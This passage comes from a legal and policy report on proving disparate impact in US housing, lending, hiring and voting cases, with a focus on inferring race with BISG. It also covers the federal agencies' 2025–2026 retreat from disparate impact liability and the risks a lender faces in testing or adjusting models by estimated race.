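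The landlord also had a substitute for missing race records, a tenant roster on which two employees had assigned a race to each person, partly by guesswork and with no reported input from the tenants. They counted 70% of tenants as Black, while the census figure for the complex's block was 37.4%. The court ruled the roster, and any expert testimony that depended on it, inadmissible as untrustworthy. Even an accurate count would not have answered the claim, because a diverse set of accepted tenants is no defence to a practice that screens out applicants unequally.

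Plaintiffs can win at trial with statistics of this general kind. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2025 NFHA Fair Housing Trends Report* describes a suit against Pelican Management, a New York landlord whose minimum-income rules shut out renters with housing subsidies. The trial judge found, among other things, a disparate impact on disabled applicants and awarded $240,540 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages. In January 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, rejected Pelican's challenge to the expert's statistical approach.

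### The make-up of neighbourhoods

When a practice affects places, the claimant can compare those places without knowing anyone's race. The largest example is *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Bank of America*, in the US District Court for the District of Maryland. The Alliance and 19 local groups alleged that the bank and its contractor, Safeguard, maintained foreclosed houses less well in non-white neighbourhoods. Between 2011 and 2018, their investigators visited houses in 37 metropolitan areas and scored each one against 35 possible faults, such as rubbish, broken windows and overgrown grass. The case concerned 1,405 of these houses.

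Houses in mostly non-white census tracts had 3.06 more faults on average than those in white tracts. About a third of the houses in non-white tracts had 11 or more faults, compared with a tenth in white tracts. The groups' expert, the sociologist Jacob Rugh, used regression to separate race from other explanations. After he controlled for 20 other factors, including some that the bank's experts had proposed, 61% of the gap remained.

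The defendants raised six objections:

- The houses were not a representative sample of the bank's holdings.
- They were not comparable with each other.
- Many of the faults were outside the defendants' responsibilities.
- A single visit could not distinguish poor upkeep from damage that predated the bank's ownership.
- The scoring was subjective.
- The records were hearsay.

The single visit was perhaps the most damaging of these. The housing department (HUD) had rejected the same method in a complaint against another bank in 2016, partly because a house in bad condition may be improving while one in better condition is getting worse. The bank's expert added that repairing a house when it was acquired would have raised its value by a median of 67% in minority tracts and 22% in white tracts, which suggested that the houses in minority tracts had started out in worse condition.

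In March 2023 the court nevertheless denied summary judgment. On average, inspections took place nearly a year after the bank acquired a house, and some faults, such as blocked gutters, depended more on routine upkeep than on the house's original condition. Rugh also found that houses the bank had owned for longer did not have fewer faults, as they would be expected to if the bank were repairing inherited damage. On robust causality, the court held that a regression need not include every measurable factor if it accounts for the major ones, and that whether it does so is a question of fact.

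The groups lost in July 2025, for reasons largely unrelated to the inspections. According to the Alliance, the court held that they lacked standing to claim damages and had not produced enough evidence of a less discriminatory alternative, the third step of a disparate impact case. In a brief supporting their appeal, which the law firm Cohen Milstein (2026) dates to 28 January 2026, the National Housing Law Project and others ask the Fourth Circuit to reverse. They say the judge also ruled that "the lack of a policy" cannot support a claim, and that adopting a new policy cannot count as the less discriminatory alternative. The 2023 ruling had accepted poor supervision of contractors as a policy.

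In March 2025, a federal court in Illinois reached the opposite conclusion in a parallel case against Deutsche Bank and its servicers. The National Fair Housing Alliance reports that the court found the evidence on maintenance sufficient for a prima facie case and left part of the dispute for a jury.

The neighbourhood comparison worked as well as it did because the claimants alleged that neighbourhoods were mistreated. Lenders make decisions about individual applicants, so a claimant suing a lender would have to show that a gap between areas also exists between Black and white applicants.

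### A disadvantage that changes from group to group

In *Noel v. City of New York*, the claimants' expert could break applicants down by race, so missing records were not the difficulty. New York then reserved half the flats in its affordable housing lotteries for people who already lived in the district. Two Black New Yorkers argued that this helped whichever group dominated a district and hurt everyone else. Their expert sorted 168 lotteries by the racial make-up of the district and broadly confirmed the pattern, finding, for example, that white applicants gained most in mostly white districts and Black applicants in mostly Black ones.

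The US District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed the disparate impact claim. The claimants had to show harm to "a particular minority group", but their own evidence showed that every group won in some districts and lost in others. The court said the claim might have succeeded if they had shown that some districts were more desirable and that the policy kept Black applicants out of them. The claimants had dropped that theory and insisted that every applicant deserved an equal chance in every lottery, whatever the district.

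A second claim, that the policy perpetuated segregation, survived. The Fair Housing Act allows claims over this harm to the whole community. The city's expert measured segregation with the Dissimilarity Index, which runs from 0, when two groups are spread across the city's census tracts in the same proportions, to 1, when they share no tract. He simulated the lotteries with and without the preference and found a trivial effect. The claimants' expert disputed its size, and the court refused summary judgment to both sides. To win, the claimants would have had to prove that the policy significantly slowed integration, but not that it harmed one particular group more than another. The parties settled in January 2024, and the city agreed to cut the reserved share to 20%, then to 15% in 2029.

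### Inferred race

The most important court test of BISG was *Clerveaux v. East Ramapo Central School District*, a dispute over school board elections north of New York City. Black and Latino voters and a local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, argued that district-wide elections let the white majority defeat the candidates minority voters preferred. They had to show that voting was racially polarized, but ballots are secret, so no record shows how any racial group voted.

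According to the legal research service Midpage, both experts used ecological inference, which estimates how groups voted by comparing results across areas with different racial mixes. Matt Barreto, for the voters, first applied BISG to the files of people who had voted. John Alford, for the school district, used census counts of citizens old enough to vote. The difference matters when turnout varies by race, because the people who vote may then be considerably whiter than the eligible population.

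The trial judge relied on Barreto's figures, found a violation of the Voting Rights Act in May 2020 and halted further district-wide elections. On appeal, according to the opinion of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2021), the district argued that she had abused her discretion in "admitting and relying on" BISG instead of the more traditional census data. The appeals court upheld the judgment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes this as accepting BISG as a reliable method for analysing vote dilution. The legal publisher Justia's summary of *Clerveaux* (2021) describes the ruling more narrowly, as finding that the trial court properly relied on expert findings that used BISG data.

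The narrower description is safer to apply to other cases. An appeals court that reviews for abuse of discretion asks whether the judge made a permissible choice on the evidence before her, so another judge could exclude a weaker BISG study without contradicting *Clerveaux*. *A Novel Method for Showing Racially Polarized Voting* (2022) describes the decision as an approval of the method. Barreto, who co-wrote the article, had been the winning side's expert, and the New York Civil Liberties Union had funded the initial research.

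The ruling should still help a claimant in lending or hiring get BISG evidence admitted, because Rule 702 sets the same standard in every federal civil case and BISG has a published literature and known error rates. The other side could also use those error rates in cross-examination.

Whether BISG estimates are enough to prove a claim is a separate question. In *Clerveaux*, the court rejected East Ramapo's argument that voters must prove that racial motives caused the election results, but a housing claimant must prove that a specific policy caused the disparity. The estimates are also used differently. Barreto needed the racial mix of voters in each area, so individual errors could partly cancel out. Someone challenging a lender needs to know whether approval varies with race among people with similar names and addresses, which BISG cannot show and *Clerveaux* does not resolve.

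Courts have been much less willing to accept race guessed from appearance. In *EEOC v. Kaplan Higher Education Corp.* (2014), the EEOC challenged an education company's use of credit checks in hiring. The company had no record of applicants' race, so the EEOC's expert obtained driver's licence photographs and had five people classify the applicants by race from them. An applicant counted as Black, for example, if at least four of the five agreed. The Sixth Circuit upheld the exclusion of this evidence, and the EEOC's case failed without it. Nobody had tested the method, and the sample was unrepresentative because about 24% of the applicants in it had failed the credit check, a much higher share than in the whole pool.

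A court could also reject a BISG study for the second of those faults if the study discards applicants below a probability cut-off, because the remaining applicants may be just as unrepresentative.

### Claims against algorithms

Lawsuits over automated decisions have mostly produced rulings at the pleading stage, where claimants have needed little data. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, Black renters with housing vouchers sued a company whose scores landlords used to screen tenants. The renters had no breakdown of the scores by race. They alleged that the score relied on credit history without accounting for the fact that a voucher guarantees much of the rent, and they pointed to general racial differences in credit scores. In July 2023 a Massachusetts federal court let the Fair Housing Act claim proceed. The company settled in 2024, so no court decided whether the score had the alleged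 discriminatory effect.

The claimants in *Huskey v. State Farm* alleged that the insurer's automated fraud screening subjected Black homeowners' claims to more scrutiny. They relied on a survey of about 800 State Farm policyholders in the Midwest, which asked about their race and their experience of making a claim. Black respondents were more likely to report having to supply extra paperwork and deal with staff repeatedly. In September 2023 a federal court in Illinois let the main disparate impact claim continue and dismissed the rest.

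A survey can help when records are missing because it links self-reported race to outcomes, which BISG does not. However, people who feel mistreated may be more likely to respond, and policyholders may misremember what happened. State Farm could raise both points under Rule 702 or at trial. A customer survey also cannot by itself show that an algorithm caused the delays.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, alleged that employers using Workday's screening software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no human had read the application. In July 2024 a California federal court let his disparate impact claims proceed past the pleading stage and accepted that Workday might be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it allowed the age claim to proceed on a preliminary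 basis as a collective action for applicants over 40. One man's rejections cannot show that a system disadvantages a group, so Mobley will need comparative evidence later in the case.

In 2026 the Second Circuit made it harder to sue software suppliers. It held that CoreLogic, a tenant-screening company, was not liable for a landlord's refusal of an applicant, because the landlord controlled everything apart from the screening and made the final decision. The court considered CoreLogic's role too remote from the refusal (Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog, 2026). Claimants in that circuit may have to sue the landlord or employer that used the system, even though the supplier is likely to hold more of the data.

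The same year, the Fourth Circuit revived a suit by nine minority applicants who allege that Navy Federal Credit Union's semi-automated underwriting disadvantages minority borrowers (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). They sued after CNN found racial disparities in the credit union's approval rates for conventional mortgages. CNN could compare those rates because mortgage lenders have to record race. The appeals court considered whether the trial judge had rejected the proposed classes too early, and did not decide whether the algorithm discriminates.

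### Testing the lender for robust causality

The robust causality test comes from housing law. For personal loans, a claimant would first have to establish that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate impact claims. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued over the federal rule that purports to end such claims. Suppose a court allows the claim against the lender and applies the housing test.

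The claimant has to name a policy as well as present statistics. A federal court in Illinois read *Inclusive Communities* this way in *County of Cook v. Bank of America Corporation*, another lending case. An objection to the lender's use of AI in general would be too vague, but a challenge to the score's cut-off or to a rule that marks down certain postcodes would be specific enough. A complaint that the lender never checked its model for racial gaps is riskier because, under the 2025 Maryland ruling, that failure would count as the lack of a policy.

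She then has to connect that policy to the gap. This is easier with software than it was with foreclosed houses, because an expert with access to the model can score the same applicants again without the disputed rule. Model B from the previous section, for example, slightly favours Black applicants over white ones with similar names and addresses but approves far fewer people from the mostly Black profile. Suppose a postcode markdown causes that shortfall, and without it people in that profile would be approved as often as people of the same race in the other profile.

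| Model B | True position of Black applicants | Weighted BISG estimate |
|---|---|---|
| With the markdown | 15 points behind | 17.2 points behind |
| Without it | 5 points ahead | 2.8 points ahead |
| Effect of the markdown | 20 points | 20 points |

The estimator misstates the racial gap both with and without the markdown, but it correctly estimates how much the markdown changes the gap. The markdown treats Black and white applicants with the same name and address alike, so the bias is the same in both estimates and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the BISG probabilities are well calibrated, a claimant could therefore have better evidence of a postcode rule's effect than of the size of the overall gap.

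This does not work for Model A, where inputs such as income and debt cause Black applicants to do worse than white applicants with the same name and address. If removing those inputs closed the entire 15-point gap, the weighted estimate would show an improvement of only 8.4 points.

The lender would also argue that it did not create the difference in incomes. Appeals courts disagree about how much weight that argument deserves. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), the landlord required adult residents to prove they were in the country legally. State-wide figures showed that Latinos were about ten times as likely as others to be affected, and the Fourth Circuit found that this established robust causality, although the landlord had not caused the difference. In *Inclusive Communities Project v. Lincoln Property* (2019), the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim that refusing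 housing vouchers harmed Black renters, even though most voucher holders in the area were Black.

*Griggs* supports the approach in *Reyes*, because Duke Power was liable even though it had not created the racial gap in high school graduation. Under that approach, a score that produces unequal approvals because incomes are unequal satisfies the first step, and the lender must then defend the score by showing that it predicts repayment. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, the lender might never have to defend Model A.

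The same disagreement affects which variables an expert should control for. A regression that includes income, debts and every other input to the score will find no effect of race, because the score alone determines approval. The lender would argue that those inputs are the major factors any sound analysis must include. The claimant would answer that the inputs are part of the practice she is challenging, and that controlling for them assumes the score is justified before the lender has had to prove it.

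## How US regulators have used, banned and abandoned inferred race

Federal regulators, like private claimants, have lacked data on race, partly because of their own rules. From 2013 the agencies enforcing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) estimated race from names and addresses, and obtained settlements worth well over $100 million. By August 2026 they had abandoned the kind of case that needs such estimates.

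### What a lender may ask

With a few exceptions, Regulation B bars a lender from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a loan. It also bars the lender from considering those characteristics in the credit decision. Neither rule expressly forbids an analyst from using BISG to estimate race afterwards from information the lender already holds, because the analyst asks the applicant nothing and keeps the estimate out of the credit decision.

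One exception is the self-test, in which a lender may ask applicants about their race to check its own compliance. The lender must tell them why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that it may not hold the answer or a refusal against them. Congress encouraged self-testing in 1996 by making the results privileged, which means regulators and applicants generally cannot obtain them, provided the lender corrects any likely violation it finds.

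The privilege covers only information the lender could not have derived from its loan files. A statistical analysis of existing files does not qualify, which rules out BISG because it uses names and addresses from those files. A lender that asks for race can therefore keep its findings confidential, but if it estimates race instead, a claimant may be able to demand the findings unless another protection applies, such as the privilege for legal advice.

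The rule is reversed for most home loans. When someone applies for a loan to buy or refinance their main home, secured on that home, the lender must ask about ethnicity, race and sex. If someone applying in person declines to answer, staff must record these characteristics as best they can from appearance or surname. Federal rules still require a version of the guesswork that the Sixth Circuit rejected as evidence in *Kaplan*. Some race entries in the mortgage data that researchers use to check BISG are therefore guesses. Since 2018 lenders have had to mark those entries, so analysts can leave them out.

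These provisions survived the amendments of 2026. The CFPB's summary of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists self-testing, mandatory monitoring data and limits on collecting protected information. In May 2026 the agency cut back a separate duty to report data on small-business loans. It removed the requirement to report prices and reasons for denial, which an outsider would need to compare how lenders treat similar businesses.

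### Ally and the car-loan cases

Car dealers arrange many of their customers' loans. A lender quotes the dealer an interest rate based on the buyer's credit risk, and the dealer may add a markup and keep part of the extra interest. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department accused Ally, one of the largest car lenders, of letting dealers charge minority borrowers higher markups than white borrowers.

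Ally had no record of its borrowers' race. The agencies calculated BISG probabilities for each borrower and used them directly in a regression of the markup. They estimated that Black borrowers paid about 0.29 percentage points more than white borrowers, Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers 0.22 more and Hispanic borrowers 0.20 more. Ally agreed to pay $80 million to an estimated 235,000 borrowers, or about $340 each, plus an $18 million penalty. It did not accept that its dealers had discriminated. In similar settlements in 2015 and 2016, Honda's finance arm agreed to pay borrowers $24 million, Fifth Third Bank $18 million and Toyota's finance arm up to $21.9 million.

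Critics first objected to the estimates. If dealers in mostly Black areas added more to everyone's loan, the regression would overstate the racial gap, as it does for the lender's Model B. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee used "junk science" in the title of their 2015 report on these cases.

Critics also wanted the agencies to control for more differences between loans, such as location and the type of car. The agencies replied that the lender's quoted rate already reflected the borrower's risk, so the markup was a separate charge. That is a good reason to leave out controls for credit risk, but a weaker reason to leave out controls for local competition between dealers.

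The CFPB's authority was also disputed. Congress had kept most car dealers outside its reach, so the agency pursued lenders for what dealers charged. Nobody had a list of the minority borrowers owed compensation, so the agencies used the estimates to identify likely recipients, some of whom had to confirm their eligibility. This meant using a method that works tolerably for averages to help decide which individuals were paid.

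Congress overturned the CFPB's March 2013 bulletin, which had warned lenders that they could be liable for dealers' markups. It could do so under the Congressional Review Act because the Government Accountability Office had decided in 2017 that the bulletin counted as a rule. President Trump signed the resolution in May 2018. The CFPB may not reissue the bulletin in substantially the same form without new legislation, but the resolution did not amend ECOA, cancel the settlements or prohibit BISG.

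### The FTC and car dealers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can pursue dealers directly, brought its own cases from 2020.

| Dealer | Year | Payment | Alleged treatment of minority buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronx Honda | 2020 | $1.5 million | Higher markups and fees for Black and Hispanic buyers |
| Napleton | 2022 | $10 million | Black buyers paid about $190 more in interest and $99 more for add-ons |
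| Passport | 2022 | $3.38 million | Black buyers paid about $291 more in interest, Latino buyers about $235 more |
| Rhinelander | 2023 | $1.1 million | Higher financing and add-on costs for American Indian buyers |
| Coulter | 2024 | $2.6 million | Latino buyers paid nearly $1,200 more in interest and add-ons |

The payments also settled complaints about unwanted add-ons and hidden charges, so they are a poor guide to the size of the racial gaps. Bronx Honda differs from the other cases because the FTC alleged that managers had told staff to charge Black and Hispanic customers more. That is disparate treatment, and the case did not depend on averages alone.

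The FTC has since disowned much of this work. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, issued in August 2026, acknowledges that the Commission had inferred race from names and addresses. It also recounts that some commissioners wanted to bring discrimination claims under Section 5 of the FTC Act as well as ECOA. Section 5 bans unfair practices in almost every industry and does not mention discrimination. The Commission deadlocked on adding a Section 5 discrimination claim against Napleton, but a majority adopted one against Passport seven months later and another against Coulter after that.

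The day after the Coulter complaint, the Commission filed a nearly identical one against Asbury, a dealer group that had refused to settle, but left out the Section 5 claim. Andrew Ferguson, then a dissenting commissioner and now chairman, inferred that the majority did not want a court to examine that claim. In July 2025, before any ruling on the ECOA claim against Asbury, the Commission let its staff withdraw it because they lacked evidence of intentional discrimination.

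Ferguson's side fairly criticized the majority for treating the higher average price as the unfair practice in the Passport and Coulter claims. Disparate impact law requires the claimant to identify a policy that caused the disparity. The Ally case, by contrast, was based on such a policy, the lender's decision to let dealers set markups and profit from them. Because so many companies settled, no judge tested how these agencies used BISG probabilities to calculate a price gap.

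### Meta's housing advertisements

The Justice Department used BISG differently in its June 2022 settlement with Meta, Facebook's owner. The department had alleged under the Fair Housing Act that Meta's software used protected characteristics to decide who saw housing advertisements. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty, and withdrew a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to measure and reduce racial and sex differences in who saw housing advertisements.

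The measurement compares the users who could have seen an advertisement, given the advertiser's choices, with those who did see it. Meta does not ask users for their race, so it estimates race with BISG and adds random noise to the totals to make them harder to trace back to any individual. Suppose that, by this estimate, the eligible audience is 30% Black and 70% white, while the viewers are 22% Black and 78% white. The settlement calls the difference the "variance". Here it is 8%, because 8% of the views would have to move from white to Black users for the audiences to match.

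Meta had until the end of 2023 to bring this figure to 10% or less for 81% of the covered advertisements when measured by estimated race, and for 91.7% when measured by sex. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, was to check the figures, and court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026.

The comparison needs only group totals, so BISG is better suited to it than to a dispute over one person's race. The totals can still be wrong, because advertising software selects people by their online behavior, which may differ by race even among neighbours with similar surnames. If it does, and Meta weights users by their BISG probabilities, the estimate will tend to understate the true difference, as such estimates did for party registration in North Carolina. An advertisement could therefore meet the 10% target on estimated race but miss it on actual race.

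### New York forbids estimates, and Colorado drafted a duty to make them

New York City took the opposite approach to missing data. Since July 2023, it has enforced a law requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then compares them as the four-fifths rule does. The city does not require tools to reach a particular ratio.

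The city department that enforces the law says in its published FAQ that an audit may not use inferred or imputed demographic data. This prohibition is in the guidance, not the ordinance. If an employer has too few records, the auditor can use other employers' data in some circumstances or run the tool on test data. The summary must state how many people were left out because their group is unknown.

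This avoids labelling anyone wrongly, but if 40% of applicants leave the race question blank, the published ratio describes only the other 60%, who may not be typical. An auditor could use BISG to check whether the applicants who left it blank differ from the rest, but could not use the result in the required calculation.

Colorado has moved towards requiring insurers to estimate race. A 2021 statute forbids them to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other characteristics. The state's governance regulation has applied to life insurers since November 2023, and an amendment extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. The regulation requires companies to oversee and test their models but does not itself prescribe a method for estimating race.

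A separate draft from September 2023 set out the prescribed method. It would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race with BIFSG, the variant that adds first names, and compare approval rates and premiums between groups. If approval rates differed by five percentage points or more and the difference was statistically significant, insurers would have to run further tests to find the variables responsible.

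A fixed trigger makes the choice of estimator important. In a population like the lender's under Model A, where Black applicants do worse than white applicants with similar names and addresses, the weighted estimator would show a true approval gap of 7 points as about 3.9 points. The insurer would then never reach the second stage. A regulator that requires estimates would need to specify both how to calculate the probabilities and how to turn them into a gap.

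### The federal withdrawal

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to stop prioritizing enforcement of disparate impact liability and to eliminate that liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot amend a statute, but it can change what agencies investigate and what their regulations contain.

The bank regulators were early to drop disparate impact. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency removed it from its guidance (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). In August 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation deleted every reference to it from its examination manual (OBA, *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual*, 2025). Its examiners now look only for evidence of disparate treatment when they check for credit and housing discrimination. The CFPB also changed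 its practice before its new rule took effect, telling Congress in its spring 2026 report that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026).

In employment, the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The June 2026 legal opinion on Title VII provided a constitutional argument for a policy already in place.

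Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination in federally funded programs. In December 2025 the Justice Department also repealed the parts of its Title VI regulations that covered unintentional effects. The Supreme Court had already ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private claimants could not sue under such regulations, but they could still complain to the department about, for instance, a police force that receives its grants. The repeal ended that option for complaints about unintentional effects.

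In September 2025, guidance from HUD, the housing department, gave priority to intentional discrimination. In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete its 2013 disparate impact regulation, which sets out the three steps for housing cases. *HUD’s Implementation of the Fair Housing Act’s Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), a formal objection from the National Consumer Law Center, adds that HUD closed seven major investigations that relied at least partly on disparate impact and cut its investigating staff by more than half. The Center litigates these cases and opposes the proposal, but whatever happens to the regulation, a tenant who complains to HUD about an unintentional disparity has little prospect of an investigation.

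HUD had tried a more limited revision in 2020, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked it before it took effect. The judge thought the changes risked "effectively neutering" disparate impact liability. Deleting the regulation is different, because a court could still apply the three-step test from earlier case law, and *Inclusive Communities* remains binding.

The FTC was the last to act. On 7 August 2026, its two commissioners voted to end disparate impact claims of every kind and all discrimination claims under Section 5. FTC staff also reviewed earlier decisions that relied on statistical analysis, and the agency agreed to relax some compliance duties for Napleton, Passport and a person formerly associated with Coulter.

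The FTC also criticized BISG, calling it one of several "dodgy statistical methodologies". It cited high error rates for racial minorities and objected that the agency had to infer the disparity before it could infer discrimination from it. Those are real weaknesses, but the FTC also listed as suspect the four-fifths rule and Fisher's exact test, a standard way to judge whether a gap in a small sample could be due to chance. Neither method involves inferring anyone's race, so self-reported race would not have answered the FTC's objection to treating an unexplained disparity as a violation.

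### Does the credit statute cover effects?

The CFPB's rule of July 2026 deleted the "effects test" from Regulation B and added a statement that ECOA does not provide for one. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) begins its reasoning with the wording of other statutes. The Fair Housing Act forbids conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home, and Title VII covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee. The Supreme Court treated such phrases as signs that Congress cared about results as well as motives. ECOA, which forbids a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other characteristics, has no comparable phrase.

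*Inclusive Communities* complicates this argument because the Court held that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans also covers disparate impact, even though that section has no phrase about results either. The CFPB answers that Congress must have assumed the section covered more than intentional discrimination, because it exempted property appraisers who consider factors other than race, and that exemption would otherwise be pointless. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, let lenders consider or ask about characteristics such as age and marital status in certain circumstances. They make sense even if ECOA covers only disparate treatment.

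The original regulation relied on a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices and cited *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB considers this legislative history too weak to overcome the statute's text. Some supporters of the agency's rule added that Congress had enacted the basic prohibition in 1974, two years before the report. The agency also fears that the threat of liability pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, which it regards as constitutionally suspect.

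The Justice Department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), an opinion written for the FTC in June, reaches the same conclusion.

On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. They are challenging its new position on disparate impact, its narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and its limits on lending programs for disadvantaged groups (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The plaintiffs say the CFPB has reversed a longstanding ban on practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. The NCLC, which represents them alongside the Legal Defense Fund, argues that the agency is departing from 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, the courts and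 regulators.

In their comments on the proposal, consumer advocates argued that ECOA's text covers disparate impact. The Supreme Court had used the words "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact in *Griggs*, shortly before Congress put them in ECOA. The advocates also noted that courts setting punitive damages under the Act must consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are not. The CFPB replied that this provision may simply distinguish degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless conduct. The advocates also cited the failure of bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. Courts tend to give failed bills little weight, because Congress can reject a bill for many reasons.

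The FTC and the plaintiffs both overstate their support in the appeals courts. The FTC maintains that no appeals court has found disparate impact liability under ECOA, while the plaintiffs describe a settled judicial consensus that such liability exists. The CFPB, which defends the FTC's position on liability, counts two appeals courts that found it with little analysis, the Ninth Circuit in 1982 and the Fifth Circuit in 1987, and two more that assumed it without deciding the question. The Supreme Court later vacated the Fifth Circuit's decision on other grounds.

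The plaintiffs' best argument is probably that the home-loan section of the Fair Housing Act is worded so much like ECOA. The CFPB's best argument is that ECOA lacks the phrase about results. Judges will have to choose between them, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Even if the plaintiffs get the old regulation back, a lender could still argue that ECOA never covered effects, and an applicant could still argue that it did if the CFPB's rule survives.

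### Whether lenders may still run BISG

Several lenders asked the CFPB to confirm they could keep using proxy analysis to check their own compliance. The agency declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to explain other laws. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reads the rule as a signal that such analysis remains acceptable. That reading goes further than what the agency said, although nothing in the amendments forbids proxy analysis.

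The new commentary to Regulation B does address decision proxies. A lender still commits disparate treatment if it designs or applies a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race, intending to favor or harm people. The lender would violate ECOA under any reading if it adopted its postcode markdown to avoid Black borrowers, but the CFPB would see no violation if the lender adopted the markdown because an algorithm identified it as profitable.

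Measurement proxies may still help prove that intention. In its opinion for the FTC, the Justice Department accepted that disparate impacts may sometimes suggest intentional discrimination. A BISG estimate could therefore support other evidence, such as an internal email or an implausible explanation for the markdown. The CFPB refused to say whether a statistical imbalance could be enough by itself and left that to the courts.

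### Who can still bring a case

In December 2026 the answer depends mainly on what the system decides and where the person lives.

| Law | Subject | Federal agencies | Others who can claim over effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All credit | CFPB, FTC and Justice Department reject effects claims | Applicants can try, but the law is unsettled |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing and home loans | HUD gives priority to intentional discrimination | Private claimants |
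| Title VII | Employment | EEOC and Justice Department have dropped effects claims | Workers and job applicants |
| Title VI | Federally funded programs | Justice Department has repealed its effects rules | No private claim |
| State law | Varies by state | None | State authorities, and individuals in some states |

Workers can still bring effects claims under Title VII, as Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns employers. Mortgage applicants can bring them under the Fair Housing Act. Someone refused an unsecured personal loan, like the applicants in the running example, is in the weakest position under federal law and may have to rely on state law.

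The same effects-test passage remains in the Federal Reserve's own version of Regulation B, which covers most car dealers. The Federal Reserve kept the power to write ECOA rules for those dealers when the CFPB took over the rest. The FTC, which enforces the Act against them, considers the Federal Reserve's view to be of limited relevance.

In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights division adopted detailed disparate impact rules under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rules cover lending, housing, employment and public services, and apply to automated decision tools. A New Jersey applicant could therefore challenge the lender's score without showing intent, however federal courts interpret ECOA. She would still have to prove the disparity, and would often need inferred data to do so because Regulation B also applies in New Jersey.

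Massachusetts has already used this kind of authority against an AI lending model. In July 2025 Earnest, a student-loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged that its underwriting harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. The model used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, so two people with the same finances could receive different scores because of where they studied. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to governance and testing requirements.

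Student loans are unsecured, so the case is close to the lender's. It is weaker as a precedent because no court ruled on the allegations and the attorney general relied on both ECOA and state consumer law. A company facing the same accusation now would argue that the ECOA claim is no longer available. The state would need to show that its own law covers unintentional effects without relying on ECOA. The 2025 executive order may add another obstacle, since it told the US Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws.

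Venable expects testing to become uneven across lenders. Mortgage companies have reason to continue because private claimants can still sue them. Some other lenders may cut back, partly to avoid producing analyses that a claimant could use against them. ECOA claims can be brought for up to five years, longer than a presidential term, but the firm thinks a future administration is unlikely to penalize unintentional effects from the period when Regulation B excluded such effects. Lenders also worry that if they change a model to narrow a gap they find, applicants from another group will sue.

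## When testing or correcting a model by race becomes unlawful treatment in the US

When a lender estimates its applicants' race, its legal risk grows the more directly the estimates affect who gets a loan. The lender in the running example could use the estimates in four ways. It could run BISG on its 10,000 applicants after the model has scored them, then compare approval rates by estimated race. It could audit two finished models this way and adopt the one with the smaller gap. It could use the estimates in training to find a model that predicts repayment and also keeps the gap small. Or it could set a lower cut-off for applicants who are probably Black.

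Most of the legal argument comes from two Supreme Court decisions, neither of them about credit. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned a promotion exam for firefighters, and *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), or SFFA, concerned university admissions. For a private lender making personal loans, the position in December 2026 is roughly this:

| Use of estimated race | Position | Main authority |
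|---|---|---|
| Auditing a finished model | Lawful | Regulation B restricts asking about race and using it in credit decisions, and an audit does neither |
| Choosing between two models by their audited gap | Contested | *Ricci* lets employers design a fair test in advance but limits corrections afterwards |
| Training with race as a constraint | Contested, and riskier | The same passages of *Ricci*, with race now shaping the model itself |
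| Setting different cut-offs | Unlawful | Regulation B for loans, Title VII for employment tests |

### Different cut-offs

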